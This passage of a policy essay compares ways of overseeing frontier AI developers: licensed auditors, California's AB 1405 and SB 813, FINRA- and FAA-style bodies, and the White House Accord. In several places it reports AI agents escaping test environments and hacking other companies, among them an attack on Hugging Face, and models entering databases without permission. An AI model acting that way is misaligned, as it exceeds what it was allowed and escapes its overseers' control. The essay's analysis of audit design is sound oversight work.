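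Koivula and Tlaie take the first TÜV as their model. In 1865, after a boiler explosion at a German brewery, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An association that insures boilers loses money when careless inspections lead to explosions, whereas the AI fund would pay nothing if an assessor missed a danger. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually reward good assessments with lower premiums, but they admit that this is difficult when one failure could cause harm worldwide.

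The plan also leaves out two parts of the Gujarat package, the re-checks and the accuracy bonus. It mentions the principle that two people should review each judgment but does not provide for a second team to repeat the tests. The fund could fairly easily have another assessor repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first team which ones, and pay more for results that the repeat tests confirm.

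Randomly assigning assessors would be harder for AI than it was for pollution audits in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure soot. Only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model thoroughly, so a developer might often get the same one. A new assessor also needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a lot of work to get started, though this gives auditors and firms more time to become friendly.

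Re-checks work best when the true value can be measured. A second inspector can measure the pollution in a plant's waste water, and a second team can repeat a test of whether a model finds software flaws, provided the developer gives both teams the same access. But neither team can reliably check a claim that a model has no hidden aims, so a bonus for matching the re-check would reward assessors even when both teams made the same mistake.

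## State-approved AI auditors: California, Connecticut and Illinois

A government can let companies hire their own auditors and still control who may do the work. Gujarat did this with its pollution auditors before the reform, but the threat of losing a certificate did little to keep them honest. Several US states are now setting up systems of outside auditors for AI. These are based partly on an academic proposal to license private checkers, which aims to work better than either public agencies or self-regulation.

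### Regulatory markets

The proposal comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark. Clark worked at OpenAI when the pair released the first version in December 2019, and he later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that legislatures and agencies can't turn their aims into technical requirements for AI fast enough. They add that when governments hand this job to industry standards bodies, as they often do, private companies make choices that voters should control, such as how much risk to accept for a gain in efficiency.

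Hadfield and Clark would divide the work like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions at banks or few accidents involving self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, apply for a license by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires each company in the industry to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the company chooses which one.
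4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the company and can penalize violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licenses.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the first version, Clark and Hadfield explain that each private regulator must meet public goals to keep its license, so the regulators would compete on other things. These are probably price, speed and how little they disrupt the company's work. Competition should also encourage them to invent better tools. For example, a private bank regulator might build software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. Clark and Hadfield think the public sector is unlikely to build such tools itself.

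All this depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. That is fairly easy for fraud, because a bank handles enough transactions for a bad month to show up in the figures, but catastrophes from frontier AI are much too rare to judge a regulator this way. Suppose a good private regulator keeps each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, while a bad one lets it rise to 1 percent. If each oversees five developers for ten years, the good one has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the bad one still has a 61 percent chance, so the government would learn very little from a clean record about which was better.

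The state could instead count lesser events, such as agents escaping from test environments, or inspect the verifiers' methods. Inspection seems necessary for frontier AI, but it requires public officials who understand the technology, and the market was supposed to reduce the need for such officials. Hadfield and Clark say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

### California's two laws

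California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One covers everyone who sells a certain kind of AI audit, and the other creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither requires developers to get an audit.

The California law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Auditors must give the state their contact details, certifications, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and a written procedure that explains why their methods are accurate. They must assign competent staff to each audit, but no official tests those staff beforehand. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering.

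The independence rules are stricter than the entry rules:

- An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. A reasonable fee from the audited company does not count as such an interest.
- It can't audit a system or process that it materially designed, built or ran.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the audited company while they are working on the audit.
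- It can't assign someone to an audit who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for the audited company until 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version lets them accept a job offer from it as soon as they finish. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer therefore has a reason to write a lenient report. The waiting periods in Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2 would close this gap.

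Licensed accounting firms meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates if the state believes a firm has broken the law. This spares large firms from following two sets of rules. However, the accountants' standards developed around financial statements, and licensing did not prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures at Enron.

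The second law creates the IVO tier. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), a company, nonprofit, university or individual can apply to become an IVO by showing expertise in assessing AI risks and submitting its proposed tests and methods. The Government Operations Agency, which runs both schemes, must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for faults such as misleading applications, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

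The ban on result-based fees would not have stopped the lenient auditor in the worked example on paid auditors, because that auditor profited from keeping the client, which California's rules allow.

Hadfield and Clark's worry about industry writing the rules also applies here. To identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers probably know the most about which tests are useful, but they have an interest in easy ones. The agency consults consumer, labor and civil society groups "as appropriate", and the law reserves no place for ordinary residents.

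Newsom brought several deadlines forward on September 18 in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), after reports that AI agents had escaped from developers' test environments and hacked other companies.

| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for becoming an IVO | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the registry of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
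| Ban unregistered audits | January 1, 2029 | Unchanged |

A governor can tell an agency to work faster but can't change when a legal ban on unregistered private auditors begins. Registration may therefore be open for 13 months while unregistered auditors can still sell the same service.

### What an approved audit covers and what it earns

A covered audit examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had auditors assess whether the AI system or model met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements. The audit as enacted looks more like TÜV Rheinland's work at the PIP implant factory, where the firm certified a quality system and never tested the implants. This kind of audit is suited to checking whether a developer follows its own safety plan. Testing what a model can do may fall outside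 the definition, though IVOs are supposed to have expertise in it.

The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and neither law requires anyone to publish it or send it to the state. An IVO files a yearly report with the agency and the legislature, but that report covers the IVO's own methods, funding and governance. The audit report must list what the auditor could not examine. Auditors must also keep their records for ten years, which would help an investigator if something went wrong.

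SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Lawmakers replaced its contents with a much stronger version of the present scheme. The attorney general would have approved private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that stopped meeting their requirements. If a certified model hurt someone, the certificate would have given the developer an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even when the facts behind it are true.

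A later draft weakened the defense to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law dropped model certification and both forms of protection. A company's audit that followed an approved standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

A law firm writing on Mondaq believes courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it acknowledges that the phrase is unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer, because the report must describe every deficiency the auditor found. An injured person's lawyers would want that list, and a developer that had ignored it would look worse than one that had never been audited. Developers with serious problems therefore have little reason to volunteer, though those with good practices might still want an audit.

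Weakening the reward for certification was probably right. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier before anybody knew whether certificates were good evidence of safety. But the change also leaves little demand for the scheme. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", and the state may end up with excellent criteria for auditors whom few developers hire.

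### Required audits in Illinois and a pilot in Connecticut

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But the law sets few qualifications for auditors. A developer that wanted an easy audit could look for a firm with little experience of frontier models, which might honestly find nothing wrong.

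The California and Illinois laws would work better together. Illinois requires audits but barely describes the auditors. California's law describes them but leaves audits voluntary. California should publish its IVO criteria in May 2027, leaving time to approve some organizations before the first Illinois audits, and Illinois could accept a California IVO as qualified. Hadfield and Clark expected something like this, with private regulators holding licenses from many governments and governments recognizing each other's standards. If Illinois does nothing, responsible developers may still use California's list, but the developers who most need a good auditor would remain free to ignore it.

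Connecticut has chosen a pilot with a cap on the number of verifiers. In a small state, a cap lets officials examine each organization closely and gives developers fewer chances to find a lenient verifier. But it also makes each approved verifier harder to replace, and established organizations could fill all the places before newer ones can apply. A pilot is most useful if it collects evidence about the verifiers, for example by having a second one repeat some of the first one's tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Otherwise, the state would learn whether verifiers and developers liked the arrangement, but not whether the verifiers' conclusions were correct.

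### Does a market reward leniency?

Keller Scholl, a critic of these schemes, argues that developers will choose the approved verifiers that work quickly and find few problems, because they want to release their models soon. Hadfield and Clark's answer is that a verifier loses its license if it falls below the government's standard.

In the same worked example, honesty paid only if exposure cost the auditor more than $5 million. Suppose the auditor has ten clients, each worth $100,000 in yearly profit, and expects to keep them for ten years. Losing its license would cost about $10 million, which is enough to make honesty pay. But if the state revoked the license in fewer than half of the cases that came to light, the auditor would again profit more from leniency.

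States may well hesitate to revoke a verifier's approval, because so few organizations can test frontier models. If a state had approved four verifiers and each was working for a major developer, removing one could stop a required audit or delay a release. Accounting had a similar problem after Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large firms. In 2005 US prosecutors chose not to indict one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly out of concern that only three would remain. Temporary suspensions, fines and bans on individual staff would give states penalties they could use more readily.

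The chance of exposure matters just as much, and California's laws do little to raise it. Under AB 1405, the state investigates when somebody reports misconduct. The law usefully protects auditors' employees who make such reports, but it does not provide for routine inspections. Regulatory markets were supposed to include government audits of the private regulators, so California's version lacks one of the parts that would answer Scholl's objection. The credit rating agencies are a worrying precedent, since federal regulators had formally recognized the largest ones for decades before the 2008 crisis.

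Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, presents IVOs as a middle course between slow government rules and companies regulating themselves. This defense is strongest as a comparison with those alternatives, because agencies would struggle to hire enough specialists and a developer that checks itself is under even more pressure to be lenient than an auditor it hires. Hadfield also sat on the expert panel behind California's November recommendations. The panel's members argue that auditors who learn to test models for catastrophic risk will make it easier to assess other harms later, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

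Those are good reasons to have private verifiers despite Scholl's objection, but the objection is a strong argument against letting developers choose their own verifiers. A public official could instead assign verifiers to developers. The verifiers could still be private and expert, and they would compete on the quality of their work.

### Making the checker pay for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about AI liability, prefers insurers to IVOs as private judges of AI safety. If the law required developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would have to judge how dangerous each model was before setting a price. An insurer that judged badly would have to pay for the damage itself, while an IVO might lose only its reputation and a client.

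Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of coverage. If the yearly chance of a disaster that uses all of it is 0.1 percent, the insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, and it might charge a little more than that. If the true chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 million, and an insurer that charged $1 million would lose about $9 million a year on average. The prospect of that loss gives the insurer a strong reason to send its own experts, insist on better safeguards or refuse to cover the model, so a developer that wanted a lenient insurer would have to find one willing to lose money.

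This only works if the insurer can pay. An insurer with $100 million in capital can't lose more than that, so a 1 percent annual chance of disaster costs it an average of only $1 million a year, which the low premium roughly covers. The state would need to check insurers' finances, as regulators already do for other kinds of insurance. That is probably easier than checking whether a verifier understands deceptive models.

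The worst AI disasters are harder to cover, since they could cost more than all insurers together could pay. Nuclear power has the same problem. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has provided for reactor operators to carry private insurance and has limited the industry's total liability for an accident, now to roughly $16 billion. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, but have no financial reason to worry about damage above the limit. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil suggests that courts could award punitive damages in smaller cases that might have turned out much worse, so that developers pay something in advance for disasters too large to compensate afterward.

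Insurers also have no long record of AI disasters to base prices on. They would have to rely on expert judgment, as a verifier does, and might charge everyone a high premium or refuse coverage. If coverage is compulsory, a refusal has the same effect as a ban, and insurers would be making a decision that arguably belongs to the public. Insurers also care only about harm that a court would make the developer pay for, so premiums will be too low if injured people can't prove what caused their losses.

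The best arrangement may be for the state to license verifiers and for the insurer to choose one and pay it. The insurer would want an accurate report, because an overly generous one would cost it money. This would remove the main conflict of interest in auditing without requiring the state to assign every auditor, and it would give verifiers the steady demand that California's voluntary scheme lacks. It would work best for cyberattacks and other harms that are large but still insurable. For a disaster that could kill millions, the state would have to limit the risk directly.

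### How SB 53 has worked

California passed its earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, as a compromise. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 instead mostly requires developers to disclose information, including reports of serious incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, defends this approach as a way out of a dilemma. A government that regulates AI too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. In the law's first year, models found unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, turning hypothetical risks into documented incidents. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs stronger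 outside evaluation and better information about incidents.

California's SB 53 requires reports only for incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has occurred, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This can exclude breakouts that hurt nobody, even though they are among the best warnings a regulator can get. Advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold that covers more incidents like the recent hackings.

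The Carnegie report's contributors also show how small this field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California Office of Emergency Services. None of these moves is improper, but a state that wants independent verifiers will recruit from people who often move between policy research, AI companies and government.

### The November recommendations

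On November 18, 2026, Newsom published the advice on stronger laws that his order had requested. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The governor's office says in its announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

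The recommendations are much closer to regulatory markets than the laws Newsom had signed ten weeks earlier.

| | California's 2026 laws | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Must frontier developers have outside checks? | No | Yes, at every stage |
| Who sets the standard? | The state sets criteria for auditors, not safety limits for models | The state sets baseline standards, and verifiers turn them into tests |
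| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who sees the findings? | The audited company | State regulators, without redactions |
| What happens to a bad verifier? | Loss of IVO status or removal from the registry | Loss of its license |
| What happens to a dangerous model? | Nothing specific | The state can order an emergency shutdown |

The most important change after the requirement itself may be that regulators would see the full findings. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would carry out continuing assessments, get sufficient access to the models and send regulators unredacted results. Neither 2026 law gives an auditor any right of access, so a developer can refuse and the auditor can only record the refusal. With the full findings, regulators could compare two verifiers' work, ask another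 team to repeat a test and notice if one verifier never found a problem.

The proposal on choosing verifiers is more tentative. According to CalMatters, the state would only "consider" assigning evaluations. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. His testimony comes from inside the market and matches the incentive in the worked example, so it deserves more weight than any auditor's promise that its own judgment is unaffected.

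Having the state assign verifiers would not remove every form of their dependence on developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used also came from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A rule about audit fees doesn't cover this kind of support. The state would also have to guarantee verifiers computing power and access, or a developer could reward a friendly team with plenty of both and make a strict one wait.

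The recommendations would add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and use it to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. CalCompute could help if auditors were able to run their tests on it. The same money could also pay for random re-checks like those in Gujarat, which would probably do more to keep auditors honest.

The shutdown power would apply when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to lift it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and investigate afterward. Holding the court review after the shutdown is sensible, because a hearing beforehand could take longer than the emergency. But the state may have the evidence it needs only if a verifier has already sent it, so the shutdown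 power would be weak without the rules on unredacted findings.

Developers would also have 48 hours to report critical incidents, instead of 15 days, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These proposals are not binding, but California's legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Assigning auditors is likely to meet more resistance than incident reporting, since it takes away a choice that developers now have.

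The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, includes a provision on verifiers, but it had not become law when California published its recommendations. A single federal license would spare verifiers from applying to each state separately and stop developers from seeking out the state with the weakest rules. It could also replace a strict state system with a looser national one if Congress did not let states require more. Until a federal law passes, the rules for choosing and removing AI verifiers will come mainly from the states, and a developer's contract with its evaluator will mostly determine what the evaluator can see.

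## An industry self-regulator or a federal agency: the FINRA and FAA models

Federal proposals for overseeing frontier AI mostly copy one of two American bodies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that polices stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government agency that must approve a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it in the US. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants a body like FINRA for AI, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants one like the FAA.

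### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress allowed stockbrokers to regulate themselves through private associations, as long as those associations registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nearly every broker must join one of them, FINRA, before dealing with the public. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. Its members fund it through fees on their revenue, staff and trades, which bring in more than $1 billion a year. Unlike an issuer under "issuer pays", a broker that dislikes a ruling can't take its fees to another regulator.

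FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and three of the seven must come from small firms, so the largest banks can't take all seven seats.

A disciplinary case can pass through four stages:

1. FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint against a firm or a broker.
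2. A panel of three hears the case. The chair is a lawyer whom FINRA employs but keeps separate from its enforcement staff, and the other two usually come from the industry.
3. The losing side can appeal to a FINRA council on which people from outside the industry hold a majority.
4. The SEC can review the result, and after that a federal appeals court can.

The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. It inspects FINRA and can remove a governor who willfully breaks the law or abuses the position. FINRA therefore combines industry knowledge with fairly strong accountability, most of which comes from the SEC.

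### FINRA's critics and the courts

FINRA failed to detect Bernard Madoff's investment fraud before it collapsed in December 2008, even though FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage firm. Madoff himself had helped to run the industry's self-regulation. FINRA said the fraud was in his advisory business, which it had no authority to examine. The SEC had that authority but missed the fraud despite detailed warnings from an outside analyst. The case is good evidence that a self-regulator can overlook an insider's fraud, but it gives little reason to think a government agency would have done better.

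A broader criticism is that FINRA lets bad brokers stay in business. In a 2019 study, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study didn't compare the industry with a similar one under a government regulator, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from self-regulation.

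The most important legal challenge came from Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that FINRA tried to expel. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An expulsion can destroy a firm within days, and the Constitution limits a private body's use of such power without government supervision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The appeals court did not settle Alpine's larger claim, that FINRA's officials use so much government power that the government must appoint them.

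An AI body designed the same way could run into this problem quickly. If a private organization could keep a model off the US market, the developer would argue that a federal agency had to review the decision before it took effect. The law would need either to provide for a very fast review or to make the private body's finding a recommendation that an agency could adopt within days.

### The Hassabis framework

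In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposes a "Standards Body" under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests in areas that affect national security. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work the month after he published the plan and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

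The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger seemed serious enough.

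Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the planned board as "majority-independent", with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. In his own text, Hassabis promises only a board that "includes" independent experts. FINRA's by-laws require a public majority on its board, and an AI body's by-laws should too.

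Under the framework, the body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers. This is sensible, because it would guard against the kind of leak OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. The 30-day limit is more worrying, since a month is barely enough for an AAL-1 audit, the most limited kind. The body would also see models only shortly before release, so it would miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test.

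It is also unclear how a voluntary phase would become compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, told reporters that international banking standards bodies worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. He called the result of voluntary compliance "a suggestion, not a standard", as quoted by TechCentral, a South African news site. FINRA has the same advantage, since a broker who ignores it can lose the right to trade.

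### What the plan leaves open

The most detailed critique came from the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, nine days after Hassabis published. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice, but list five problems its designers would have to solve.

- **Independence.** FINRA's public majority does not fully protect it, because public governors can acquire their own ties to the industry over time.
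- **Secrecy.** No FINRA inspection has ever produced a national security secret, while an AI evaluation might do so routinely. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not accept an American body that the industry pays for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
- **Access and talent.** Developers employ most of the experts and now decide what outside evaluators see, one release at a time.
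- **Measurement.** The science of testing frontier models is unsettled.

Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that the Hassabis plan mostly gives to one body. Someone without industry funding would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The industry would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organization RAND, would run the evaluations. A developer's money could then buy better tools for everyone without influencing the standard or the result.

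Money from a neutral source is a better answer to the funding problem than a public majority on the board, but it is hard to find. Congress could supply it but could also cut it, as it did for the Yucca Mountain hearings. A good deal of private money for AI research comes from people who have invested in AI companies, and the UN panel on AI has already had trouble over such donors.

Nguyen and colleagues also want a single agreement to cover multiyear funding and access to models, including those a company uses only internally, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either one. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring instead of a single test result. That makes sense for a product that changes every few weeks, but the PIP implants came from a factory with a certified process, so the body should also test some models.

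### A standards body without the government

By mid-July the White House was reviewing a proposal, modeled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which retells a report by the technology news site The Information.

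Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against AI companies creating their own standards body (Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) attributes this to CNN). Meta holds that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

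In late September The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the name is tentative and that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and decide which outside auditors are qualified. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some people involved wanted it to, because they thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing center, lacked the resources to do it.

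There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026, and the reports do not explain how the Standards Authority would enforce anything. The reported candidates for chief executive include Sriram Krishnan, who said as a White House adviser that there would be no "FDA for AI". Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He may well be one of the best-qualified people for the job, but the OpenAI seat would probably make him an industry member under FINRA's test for public governors.

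Without government backing, a self-regulator would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. A developer could leave the Standards Authority or never join, and a company it treated unfairly could not appeal to an agency like the SEC. The companies would also lose some legal protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that SEC supervision could shield stock exchange rules from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit supply. If three rival AI companies agreed to slow down without agency supervision, they might be breaking that law, and opponents could argue in court that they were a "cartel," the word Gomez used.

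The Standards Authority could still be useful for writing standards. If it published a good definition of a qualified auditor, California or Illinois could adopt it. But the companies would be writing the rules for the people who check them, which is Hadfield and Clark's complaint about industry standards bodies.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of control in each company:

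1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

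Banks and other large companies have similar layers, which suit a claim that a company follows its own safety plan. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it does not specify auditor qualifications or testing methods, or require the results to be published. No agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties.

The Accord is closer to Meta's position than to Hassabis's, since each company arranges its own checks and no common body compares them. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex models, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Duball also notes that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the attack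 on Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI already had staff doing something like the second layer's job, and they needed someone with the power to overrule executives.

The board committee is supposed to provide that power. This could work in a company whose directors are willing to confront the chief executive. But at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors, so the committee would not be very independent of him.

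On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on the first dates. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA when he led the SEC from 2017 to 2020. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part in its place. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists the deadlines:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
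- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anybody can ask in January whether Nvidia has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor carefully. As under Illinois's law, the auditor could be a firm with little experience of frontier models.

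### A federal agency with examiners

Amodei argued in June 2026 for a federal agency that would have the power from its first day to block the release of a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The article contrasts this with Hassabis's plan, which would start out voluntary. It also reports a worry about both plans: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and staff to get through a complicated approval process, but a start-up does not. A high threshold for coverage would reduce that problem but could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

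The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sets out a much more detailed agency plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan would cover developers that have started to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would regularly review the computing threshold, because better methods let companies build strong models with less computing power.

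Each developer would publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards. Government examiners would then judge whether the developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. ARI would never let a private body make the second judgment, which has no equivalent in California's SB 53.

Some examiners would run tests on models. A standing team would study the company itself, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do at the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later, in three phases:

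| Phase | Who examines each type of risk |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government, and an approved verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | One approved verifier that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

The government would still conduct some of the examinations in every phase. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, no verifier could earn more than a set part of its income from one developer, and a marked difference between two reports would prompt a review. Even a modest government share would strongly discourage leniency. If the government repeated one examination in ten, always caught a false report when it did, and the verifier then lost its license, the verifier in the earlier example would face an expected loss of $1 million a year for a gain of $100,000.

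ARI's plan includes more of the Gujarat reforms than any other AI proposal so far. Its biggest assumption is that the government can hire enough people who understand frontier models, and it offers little on this beyond special pay and hiring rules. Bank supervision also shows that examiners need to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

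| | FINRA | Hassabis's Standards Body | Standards Authority, as reported | ARI's regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | New federal partnership | Agreement among companies | New act of Congress |
| Who pays? | Member firms, by compulsory fees | Mostly industry | Not published | Government; developers pay for private verifiers |
| Who must take part? | Nearly all brokers | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer | Nobody | The largest developers |
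| Can it stop a product or a firm? | Yes, subject to SEC review | Only after the voluntary phase | Not published | Yes, subject to the courts |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has the power that Amodei wants for an AI agency, and it still approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a fatal design flaw. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

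US law lets the FAA delegate checks to employees of the companies it oversees. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did these checks, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people. Boeing first told the FAA that the plane's flight-control software could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and many of the FAA staff who assessed the system's safety did not know about the change.

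A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, a delay that Boeing classed as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were checking the aircraft for the FAA knew this, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Their job was to represent the public, but Boeing decided their pay and promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who did this work and responded said they had felt undue pressure.

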